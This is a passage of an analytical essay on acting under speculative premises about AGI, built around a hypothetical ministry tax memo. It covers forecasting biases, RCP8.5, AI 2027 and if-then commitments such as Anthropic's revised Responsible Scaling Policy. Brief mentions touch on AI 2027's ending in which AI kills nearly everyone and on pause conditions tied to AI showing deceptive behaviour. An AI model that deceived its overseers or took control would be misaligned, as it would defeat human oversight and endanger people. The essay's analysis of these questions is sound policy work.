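Hansson adds that fears tend to persist after the reasons for them are gone. In July 1974 biologists voluntarily put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and in February 1975 they agreed on safeguards and resumed. Decades of evidence have since supported that decision, he says, yet much of the ethical literature still treats genetic modification as a technology with largely unknown effects.

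In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) based the charge of waste on the nearer problems that ethicists neglect. A nanoethics book's editors had suggested that it is better to raise an irrelevant concern than to be unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that ethicists have limited time, and that discussing mind-reading leaves less of it for problems such as how remote monitoring will change patients' dealings with doctors. They also thought that ethicists made nanotechnology's promises more credible simply by discussing them, and that this was why its most visionary promoters were the first to call for ethical debate. They wanted "reality checks" but noted that few institutions had any incentive to provide them.

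This disagrees with Roache less than it appears to. Anyone who weighs the value at stake must also count the value of what they neglect, so both sides should accept that a remote possibility deserves some attention but can get too much. The remaining dispute is over how much attention a particular possibility deserves, which depends partly on its probability.

In 2010 Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment, defended speculative work by proposing to call it "explorative philosophy" and keep it apart from applied ethics, which advises people on what to do. Its practitioners would have to make clear what kind of knowledge about the future they were using. Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, makes a similar distinction. Asking whether a surgeon would have to take a completely safe pill that removed fatigue can teach us something about professional duties. But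 a college of surgeons can't use the answer to decide what to say about modafinil, a real drug that has side effects and doesn't work equally well for everyone.

Even Nordmann accepts that philosophers may use wild scenarios to think about human nature, as long as they don't believe them. The ministry's memo falls between exploration and advice, since the minister wants to use it to make decisions. It is therefore more useful than a thought experiment, but also more likely to mislead.

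### Critics who accept the promise

People who fear a technology can spread belief in it as effectively as people who sell it. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel called this "criti-hype" in 2021. According to *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, he meant criticism that depends on the hype around its target and adds to it.

The paper's example is software sold as able to recognise emotions. A campaigner might warn that the police will use it to read protesters' feelings. If lawmakers responded to that fear alone, they would leave people unprotected when employers used the software in hiring. They would also reinforce the makers' claim that it can detect emotions. A critic who said instead that the software doesn't work would avoid both problems.

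UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* criticizes the 2023 open letter, signed by more than 27,000 people, that called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The essay accuses the news media of repeating the letter's dramatic claims uncritically and drawing attention away from surveillance, data theft and the treatment of workers. This criticism has some merit, because a warning that a product could overpower humanity also advertises the product. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that hype always benefits some people at the expense of others, and that some people are better able to create it than others.

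But the charge works only if the critic's premise is false or poorly supported, and that requires separate evidence. The case against emotion recognition, for example, rests on evidence that the products fail. UMBAU's essay dismisses the open letter's central claim as nonsense on the grounds that ChatGPT was merely a sophisticated text generator. Systems descended from the same methods have since solved research-level mathematics problems, so that dismissal is less convincing now. A warning about a real danger also doesn't become false because it helps to sell something.

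A critic can reduce the problem by stating the condition openly, as in "If this software could read emotions, police use would be dangerous, but we have seen no evidence that it can." The manufacturer can't quote that sentence in its favor. Similarly, the ministry can discuss how AI would affect tax receipts without repeating a company's claims about its next model.

### What imagining an outcome does to its probability

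Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated his chances of winning higher than those who imagined a Ford victory did. According to Kitzmann and Mistele, in *The Availability Heuristic*, the participants knew that the exercise was hypothetical.

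In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a postseason game. The effect did not appear in their predictions of the team's record. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the imagined result, which made no further difference. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely once it is easier to imagine.

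Several later studies found similar effects with other events. In one from 1982, researchers gave some homeowners information about cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying it. About 47% of those who had imagined it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those given information. These studies changed both the event and the measure, so they are better evidence for the general effect than for any estimate of its size.

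Imagining an event doesn't always make it seem more likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked people to imagine catching a disease. People thought they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were easy to picture, but *less* likely when the symptoms were vague. Earlier studies had found that repeatedly imagining future events made them seem more likely, but *Coming to Grips With the Past* (De Brigard et al., 2013) found that repeatedly imagining how one's own past could have gone differently made those alternatives seem less plausible. An AGI scenario concerns the future, and its author usually works hard to make it vivid, so we would expect imagining it to make it seem more likely.

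A forecast is usually vivid because it is detailed, and added detail should lower its probability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) tested whether professional forecasters followed this rule at a conference in Istanbul in 1982. The 115 participants, most of them analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, estimated the chances of events in 1983. Separate groups saw the short and long versions of each forecast.

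| Event in 1983 | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| The United States and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% |
| The Soviet Union invades Poland, *and* the two countries completely suspend relations | 0.47% |

Experts asked about an invasion and a break in relations together rated the combination more than three times as likely as other experts rated the break alone, although every future that contains both events also contains the break. No expert contradicted himself, because nobody saw both versions. The invasion probably gave the first group a reason for the break that the second group had not thought of.

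Researchers have found this error, the conjunction fallacy, in many later experiments. Most used simpler puzzles, such as whether a woman with a history of activism is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Asking how many of 100 such women fit each description often reduces the error, sometimes greatly. A forecaster can similarly ask in how many of 100 possible futures an event happens, though she has no actual set of futures to count.

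Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a more worrying result, because the exercise that produced it was meant to improve people's thinking. Tetlock asked specialists to judge possible futures for Canada, including the separation of Quebec, and for Japan. As they worked through more detailed scenarios of how each future might come about, they raised the probabilities of so many outcomes that the totals exceeded 100%, although only one of the outcomes could happen. The more flexible thinkers, whom Tetlock called foxes and who were generally his better forecasters, were the most affected, because they found it easier to see how almost anything could happen.

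Suppose a specialist initially thinks Canada has a 60% chance of staying together and a 40% chance of breaking up. After imagining several ways each could happen, she raises her estimates to 75% and 55%, which add up to 130%. If she had imagined only ways Canada could break up, she would have noticed nothing wrong with the 55%.

Tetlock's experiments covered two countries and a modest number of specialists, so they provide little evidence of how large the effect is elsewhere. But the underlying pattern is well established. People generally judge an outcome more probable when someone lists the ways it could happen, and studies have found this among both doctors and students.

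The same problem can affect estimates of conditional probability. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) found that people's answers tended to be too high when they were asked, "What is the probability that event *y* will occur under condition *x*?" Naming the outcome draws attention to whatever in the condition would produce it. An economist who asks how likely a fall in receipts is, given Premise A, will therefore think of reasons for a fall more easily than reasons for any other outcome. Her 80% for P(C|A) could be too high even if her 30% for A is not.

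### A high-end case that became "business as usual"

Climate change, Nordmann's example of a sensible debate, later produced a well-documented case of the same drift. Climate scientists needed a small set of standard pathways so that different teams could run their models on the same inputs. They settled on four and named each after its approximate warming influence in 2100, in watts per square metre. The highest, RCP8.5, described a world with rapid population growth, slow technical progress, heavy coal use and no climate policy. It lay at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available.

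The scientists who built the set did not assign probabilities to the pathways. But RCP8.5 was the only one of the four without climate policy, so it was tempting to call it "business as usual". It was also useful for research, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in a model's results. Many papers and news reports later presented its effects as what would happen if governments did nothing more.

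Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters (2020) criticised this in a comment in *Nature*. They pointed out that RCP8.5 required coal use to rise about fivefold by 2100, which would take more coal than some estimates say is recoverable. It leads to almost 5°C of warming by the end of the century, but they thought the policies then in place would lead to about 3°C. They considered the pathway still useful for studying extreme risks, but asked researchers to stop presenting it as the most likely outcome and to say how probable different scenarios were.

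Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied in the same year that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of RCP8.5, and that RCP8.5 remained a good guide up to 2050. This is a fair defence of using it for the next few decades, but not for 2100, because the pathways separate most in the second half of the century, when the coal would have to be burned.

This could happen without any deception. An author could write "under RCP8.5" in her methods, "under business as usual" in her summary and "will" in the press release, and each change would look like a rewording into plainer English. Readers treated one of the four pathways as the forecast even though scientists had developed the other three just as carefully.

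### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes the arrival of superhuman AI month by month. By March 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has AI that can replace its best programmers, and further breakthroughs follow within months. In one of the story's two endings, the companies race on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone, while in the other they slow down and people keep control.

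AI 2027 presented its scenario as a best guess about what the coming of superhuman AI might look like, not just as an assumption. But it said in a note that its authors' median dates for AGI were somewhat later, and that the story showed something closer to their mode, the single most likely year. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028.

The mode and the median can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI these chances of arriving in each year:

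| 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 14% | 12% | 10% | 44% |

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but also thinks there is an 80% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of 2027. Her median is 2030. If she writes a story set in 2027, she can truthfully call it her best guess, but readers who take that to mean she expects AGI that year will misunderstand her.

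The scenario reached a very large audience for a document of its kind. *The New York Times* covered it as a forecast, and the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had read it. Critics attacked both the story and the statistical model behind its dates. When the authors later published longer timelines, *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. Part of that delay was a real change in their forecasts, and the rest was the gap that had always existed between the story's dates and their median forecasts. They have since added a clarification to the scenario.

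In February 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated, very roughly, that progress on the measures they could quantify was 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If that pace held, the AI programmer that the scenario places in March 2027, 23 months after publication, would take about 35 months and arrive around March 2028. That is later than in the scenario but much earlier than most experts expected in 2025. The grading covers only the scenario's opening, so it is weak evidence about whether AI would then improve as explosively as the scenario describes.

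Because *AI 2027* contains dates and numbers, its predictions could be checked against what happened. A vaguer story would have been harder to mistake for a forecast but also harder to learn from. The main weakness of *AI 2027* as a guard against belief in its premise is that both endings share the same fast opening. A reader who compares them learns a lot about possible responses to superhuman AI, but never has to imagine 2027 passing without it. *AI 2027* also offered prizes for alternative scenarios, apparently because its team saw that more was needed.

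### Safeguards for the ministry's memo

The simplest safeguard is to repeat the condition wherever the conclusion appears, including in the summary and chart titles. "Receipts fall by 12%" should always be written as "if Premise A and the five added premises hold, receipts fall by 12%". Once the economists have discharged the premise, they have established only the conditional, and the history of RCP8.5 suggests that a conditional result can be taken for a forecast when writers drop the condition. Repeating it mainly protects the memo from misquotation. The experiments give little reason to think it will also keep readers from believing A, since Carroll's students knew they were imagining things and their expectations still changed.

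Explaining a rival scenario has better experimental support. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) had people explain either one or two possible outcomes of an event, then judge how likely various outcomes were. Across three experiments, explaining a second outcome reduced the bias toward the first, even when the two weren't opposites. Koriat and colleagues cite this result as evidence that the method works. Explaining an implausible alternative did not reduce the bias, so a token rival would not help.

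Other studies have found benefits from considering the opposite of one's view, though results vary with the task. In forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011, about an hour of training made volunteers roughly 6 to 11% more accurate. Considering alternatives was only one of several techniques taught, so it can explain only part of the improvement.

For the ministry, a serious rival would be a world in which AI still needs a lot of checking in 2030. Suppose that AI can then do tasks carrying only a quarter of office pay instead of half, that employers hand over half of that work, and that displaced workers make up three-quarters of what they lose. The fall in taxable pay is

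0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.0125

or about 1%. If pay per hour also rises by 5% over the five years, as it might in an ordinary period, receipts in 2035 are nearly 4% higher than in 2030. These figures are as invented as those in the main scenario. The economists should give them the same number of pages, the same charts and the same care over what happens to particular towns and occupations.

The order in which people consider the two sides also matters. In a 1984 experiment by Stephen Hoch that Koriat and colleagues describe, participants gave reasons why a future event might and might not happen, and whichever side they considered first influenced their judgments more. The economists could have two people draft the scenarios separately, then print half the copies of the memo with each scenario first.

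Thinking of one or two rivals to a premise is probably better than thinking of ten. Kitzmann and Mistele describe an experiment in which people recalled either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they had found the task so hard. Similarly, Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found in 2002 that listing many ways a past event could have turned out differently made the actual outcome seem more inevitable. An economist who struggles to think of a tenth alternative to Premise A may conclude that there isn't one.

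Tetlock's specialists became less coherent when they considered many scenarios, and this safeguard could have the same effect. The economists therefore need to check that their probabilities add up to 100%. If they write both scenarios and then give Premise A a 45% chance of being true and a 75% chance of being false, the total is 120%, so at least one figure has risen for no good reason. Scaling both down gives 37.5% and 62.5%, which are coherent, but the probability of Premise A is still above the 30% they started with.

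They will notice that last difference only if they wrote down the 30% beforehand, so stating one's own probability separately helps the writer as well as the reader. The economists should record an estimate for Premise A before they start and again when they finish. If it has risen from 30% to 45%, they should be able to name the new evidence, such as a test result or a fall in prices. If they can point only to the memo, they should go back to 30%. To guard against inflated conditional predictions, they could also ask a colleague who has not worked on the memo what she would expect to happen to tax receipts under Premise A, before telling her which result they have in mind.

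A published probability also saves readers from guessing one, as readers of RCP8.5 did, but it won't completely control how they feel about the outcome. Flugstad and Windschitl (2003) gave people a doctor's estimate of the chances in a hypothetical surgery, along with the doctor's reasons. Those who read positive reasons were more optimistic than those who read negative ones, although the estimate was identical. Similarly, a minister who reads "30%" after forty pages on how AI could replace office workers may take it as a high number. The estimate should therefore come before the scenario, together with the main reasons why A might be false. *AI 2027* gave its medians in a note, where most readers would not find them.

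With all three safeguards, the summary on the memo's first page could read:

> We think there is about a 30% chance that AI will do most computer-based office tasks at or below human cost by the end of 2030 (Premise A). This may not happen, because checking AI's work could remain expensive. If Premise A and our five added premises hold, wage-tax receipts in 2035 will be about 12% lower than in 2030. In our rival scenario, where Premise A is false, they will be about 4% higher. We put the chance of a fall of more than 10%, from any cause, at about 28%.

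## Deciding what to do when the premise may be false

The minister can act on the memo without believing Premise A. She can prepare for a fall in receipts that will probably never come, just as she insures her house without expecting a fire.

### When preparing is worth the cost

Suppose that the ministry could write the law and build the computer systems for a new levy on company profits, which it would collect only if wage-tax receipts fell. In this invented example, preparing costs $3 billion whatever happens. If Conclusion C comes true and receipts fall by more than a tenth, having the levy ready saves $20 billion in emergency borrowing and rushed spending cuts. On average, preparing is worth the cost if

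P(C) × 20 > 3

or in other words if P(C) is above 15%. The economists put P(C) at 27.5%, which makes the expected saving $5.5 billion, so the ministry should prepare.

The minister can also work out how likely A has to be. The economists gave C an 80% chance if A is true and a 5% chance if it is false, so

P(C) = 0.80 × P(A) + 0.05 × (1 − P(A)) = 0.05 + 0.75 × P(A)

This is above 15% whenever P(A) is above 0.10/0.75, or about 13%. An official who gives A a 20% chance and one who gives it 70% should therefore make the same decision, without first having to settle their argument about AI. The sceptic who gives A a 2% chance should decide differently, because her expected saving is only $1.3 billion.

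The threshold for A also depends on P(C|A), which the economists may have set too high. Halving it to 40% raises the threshold to about 29%.

| P(C\|A) | P(A) has to be above | Expected saving if P(A) is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13% | $5.5 billion |
| 50% | 22% | $3.7 billion |
| 40% | 29% | $3.1 billion |
| 20% | 67% | $1.9 billion |

If P(C|A) is 40%, preparing the levy is about as good as not preparing it. If P(C|A) is below 15%, the levy would not be worth preparing even if A were certain. Either of the economists' two estimates could fall by about half before the decision changed, but the estimate of P(C|A) is probably easier to improve. The economists can study what employers and office workers did when earlier software took over clerical work, whereas nobody can list the advances that A requires.

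The saving would be $20 billion only if the levy worked. If it had an even chance of working, the average saving would be $10 billion and P(C) would have to exceed 30% to justify the cost of preparing, so the ministry should not prepare. The calculation is also valid only if preparing does not change the chance of C. That seems fair, since one ministry's draft tax is unlikely to make AI companies give up on office software.

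### Very small chances of very large losses

This method becomes unreliable when the probability is tiny and the loss is enormous. Suppose someone warns the minister of a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 quadrillion, dozens of times the world's yearly output. The expected loss is $10 billion, so spending $3 billion to prevent it seems worthwhile. But if the chance is one in ten million, the expected loss is $1 billion and she should refuse. Hardly anyone can tell these two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened.

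Spending the $3 billion might itself have a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an equal catastrophe, perhaps by taking staff away from planning for pandemics. The calculation then depends on which remote possibilities somebody thought of, and it favours whoever names the largest loss. In Nick Bostrom's dialogue "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), an unarmed mugger gets Pascal's wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it outweighs the money.

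Roache was right that an unlikely event can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough, but the estimate of its probability should be based on some evidence. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid strike from craters and surveys of the sky, but there is no comparable record for most claims about AGI.

Sarma and colleagues see this danger in the common argument that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon. They warn that, taken to extremes, this argument can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. The harm from excessive caution is also easy to overlook, because nobody can count the research that never took place. They favour actions that would be useful in many futures. The levy has some of this merit, since it would also help after a deep recession.

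### Assumption-based planning

Even if the ministry decides to prepare, A may turn out to be false or come true earlier than expected. Assumption-based planning is a method for finding the assumptions that could ruin a plan and deciding what to do about them. James Dewar explains its five steps in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), using the example of a romantic dinner on a restaurant's patio.

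The planner begins by listing the plan's assumptions. The diner assumes that he and his guest are both free on Friday, that the restaurant has a table and that the evening will be warm. He may also assume, without noticing, that his guest likes seafood. Dewar suggests showing the list to other people and telling them it contains all the important assumptions the planners could think of, which invites them to add any missing one that seems obvious to them.

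Next, the planner looks for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, meaning that the plan depends heavily on them and events could easily overturn them. The guest's availability is load-bearing in any case, but it is much more vulnerable on a first date than on a spouse's birthday. The ministry's list might begin like this:

| Assumption behind the levy | If it fails | How easily it could fail |
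|---|---|---|
| A comes true around the end of 2030 | The levy is unnecessary, or too late | Very easily, since A has only a 30% chance |
| Employers hand over the work between 2031 and 2035 | Receipts fall too early for the levy, or hardly fall | Fairly easily |
| Employers' savings become profits that the country can tax | The levy raises little money | Fairly easily, if foreign AI companies keep most of the gain |
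| Population follows the usual forecast | Receipts differ slightly | Not easily in so few years |

The ministry's assumption about profits plays the same role as the seafood. It has nothing to do with how AI works, so economists who have spent months thinking about AI could easily miss it. The ministry's ordinary budget also rests on a hidden assumption, that A is false.

The decision to prepare requires only that A have more than a 13% chance of being true, so the ministry should watch for evidence that would lower its estimate below that figure, as well as for evidence that A will come true early.

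The third step is to choose signposts, observable events that would show an assumption becoming more or less credible. For the diner, a forecast of rain on Friday morning is a signpost. For A, the national statistics office could test AI every year on a sample of the listed office tasks and publish the share of hours that AI can do at or below human cost. The ministry could set its signpost at an eighth by the end of 2028, because a share that doubles every year would grow from an eighth then to half by the end of 2030.

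Suppose there is a 90% chance of seeing that result if A is going to come true, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Seeing it would raise the economists' estimate for A from 30% to

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 66%

and a lower result would reduce their estimate to about 5%. These fall on opposite sides of the 13% threshold, so the test would settle whether to build the levy. If the result changes the chance of C only by changing the chance of A, waiting for it is worth $3.2 billion on average after costs. Preparing at once is worth $2.5 billion. Waiting is better because the ministry would usually avoid paying for a levy it did not need. But if the delay reduced the saving from $20 billion to less than about $17 billion, it should start now.

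The fourth step is to find *shaping actions*, which make an assumption more likely to hold. The diner can book a table. The ministry has little influence over A and may not want it to come true. If it stopped requiring people to sign AI-prepared accounts, checking would become cheaper and A more likely, which could cause the loss of revenue it fears. It would do better to try to make the assumption about profits more likely to hold, perhaps by negotiating with other countries over how to tax foreign AI suppliers.

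The last step is to find *hedging actions*, which prepare for an assumption's failure. If the diner's car is unreliable, having it repaired is a shaping action and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. The ministry should consider both ways A could fail. If A never comes true, the ministry has wasted at most $3 billion, and most of the danger disappears. Google DeepMind's team likewise said of its own plan that most of the danger would disappear if progress hit a wall. If A comes true in 2028, the ministry faces the loss without the levy. This second failure is worse, so the ministry could hedge against it by keeping its debt low enough that it could borrow for a few years.

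The evidence that this method works is mostly anecdotal. Dewar acknowledges that it is hard to count the surprises it has prevented. In late 2000, his team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume an endless boom. The head of planning was taken aback, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. In 1987, the team found that a proposed American military doctrine tacitly assumed the country would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and the finding led to changes in the doctrine. Both stories come from the method's developer, and neither compares planners who used the method with planners who didn't. Listing possibilities also does no good if people dismiss them. Dewar's book opens with American officers in 1940 rejecting out of hand the suggestion that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii.

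### Forecasts as scenarios

RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting, by Sarma and colleagues, gives governments similar advice. It endorses no forecast and recommends treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be serious, without first agreeing on its probability. This approach is sensible when agreement is impossible, but calling a scenario "plausible" is already a rough judgement of probability, and a government that can't prepare for everything will need to make more precise ones.

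The review also recommends *triggers*, observable developments that would make a government reassess its plans. It offers two examples that would call for revising the assumptions behind scenarios in which AGI comes late:

- AI systems can complete software projects that last several weeks without human help.
- AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

Neither is easy to check in late 2026. METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, which is far short of several weeks. Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude "led" in August, 26%, covers only one company and may not measure what RAND's researchers mean by "substantially automate".

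Different decisions also need different triggers. Sarma's team thinks that security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, even before anyone sells it, while help for workers can respond to actual job losses and changes in wages. But a government needs years to set up retraining programmes, make room in its budget or introduce the levy, so it has to do these things before the losses appear.

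The review advises against treating its indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached other milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years ago, and none of them changed policy dramatically. The researchers infer that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people will dispute their significance once they are reached. One could instead conclude that governments failed to respond because they had not committed to anything.

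The review's figures need checking against their sources, because large language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of its text. The researchers directed and revised the drafts, and found wrong dates, misattributed quotations and citations of papers that do not exist. Each researcher then checked every reference. Even so, one chapter reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, while a table in the next chapter lists that test among those where leading models remain "well below expert level". These statements are hard to reconcile without knowing what score the researchers count as expert. Readers can judge the advice about planning without relying on such figures.

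### If-then commitments

A government or company can go further than setting a trigger for reassessment by promising a specific response. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky describes a company promising to have certain protections ready if an AI model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the protections aren't ready. Until the capability appears, the company has to do little more than test for it.

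Karnofsky's main example is a model that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Suppose that a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, would have perhaps a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon with the model's advice. The company could then release the model only in a form that reliably withheld such advice, and it would have to store the model securely enough that terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. If it could not do both, it should neither release the model nor keep it.

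Karnofsky thinks such a commitment could appeal both to people who expect the capability soon and to people who expect it very late or never. The first group expects important protections, and the second expects to pay only for some tests. The ministry could make a similar offer to its own sceptics by promising to build the levy only if AI can do an eighth of office work by the end of 2028.

But the sceptics will accept the offer only if the test is good enough to change their minds. A sceptic who gives A a 2% chance would raise her estimate to only about 8% after the result described above, because the test has a 20% chance of a false alarm. That is still below 13%, so she would be promising to build a levee that she would still think a waste of money. If the chance of a false alarm were only 5%, the same result would raise her estimate to about 27%, and she could agree to the commitment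 in advance. People who disagree about the future can therefore share an if-then commitment only when they agree on what would count as strong evidence.

Such evidence is hard to get for the weapons example. The most direct experiment would give novices a model and see whether they could make a weapon, which nobody should do. Testers can instead give novices harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these are slow and expensive, so most testers only ask the model questions about biology or chemistry. Easy questions are much better for ruling the capability out than for establishing it, because a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be able to replace an expert adviser, but a model that does well may not be able to either. Karnofsky proposes a *buffer*, which means acting when tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof.

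### Signposts that come too late or that people dispute

In 2026 Anthropic rewrote one of the best-known sets of if-then commitments, partly because of this problem. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter protections when its models passed certain levels of capability. Anthropic (2026) announced the third version on 24 February and said that these levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

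The buffer let Anthropic introduce the stricter protections in May 2025 as a precaution, without waiting for certainty. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and an ambiguous result was too weak for that. Karnofsky joined the company full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that he now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to convince the world.

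The new version dropped the commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). It kept the protections already in use and added regular public reports on risk. It also replaced one of the old thresholds, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The new, much higher threshold is a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

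Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have required very expensive protections or even a pause. They were critical of the changes at first but came to think it better to admit that a commitment is unrealistic than to keep one the company won't follow. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

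Others think the episode shows that the commitment never bound anyone. In the online discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that he had written about escape clauses before. In his 2024 article, he did suggest a clause releasing a company if a less careful rival was about to overtake it. But he also wrote plainly that developers will delay their models if necessary, and several Anthropic employees had told the commenter that the policy was binding. Karnofsky's best argument for flexibility is that a rigid promise can force people to do something that no longer makes sense. That is a good reason to plan for revisions, but outsiders have little to rely on if the company alone decides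 when to make them.

Signposts can also fail because people stop regarding them as important once they appear. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes what someone might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, and argues that companies should pause because AI has now met or nearly met such conditions. The argument is weaker than it looks, because it is easy to choose conditions after seeing which ones have come true. But it is a good reason to write signposts down beforehand, along with why they would matter.

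To avoid some of these difficulties, the ministry should leave the yearly test to the statistics office, which does not have to pay for the levy and so has less reason to prefer one result. The ministry also has to allow for delay. If the office takes a year to publish its results, the figure available at the end of 2028 will describe the end of 2027, when AI on course to meet A might be doing only a sixteenth of office work. The signpost would then have to be a sixteenth, which is so low that many people would see no reason to act on it.

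People will probably argue about a result close to the line, so the ministry should decide in advance how to respond to such a result. It could draft the law, which is fairly cheap, and put off building the computer systems until the next year's test. Parliament could also write the signpost and the response into law. A later parliament could still repeal them, but it would have to do so in public.
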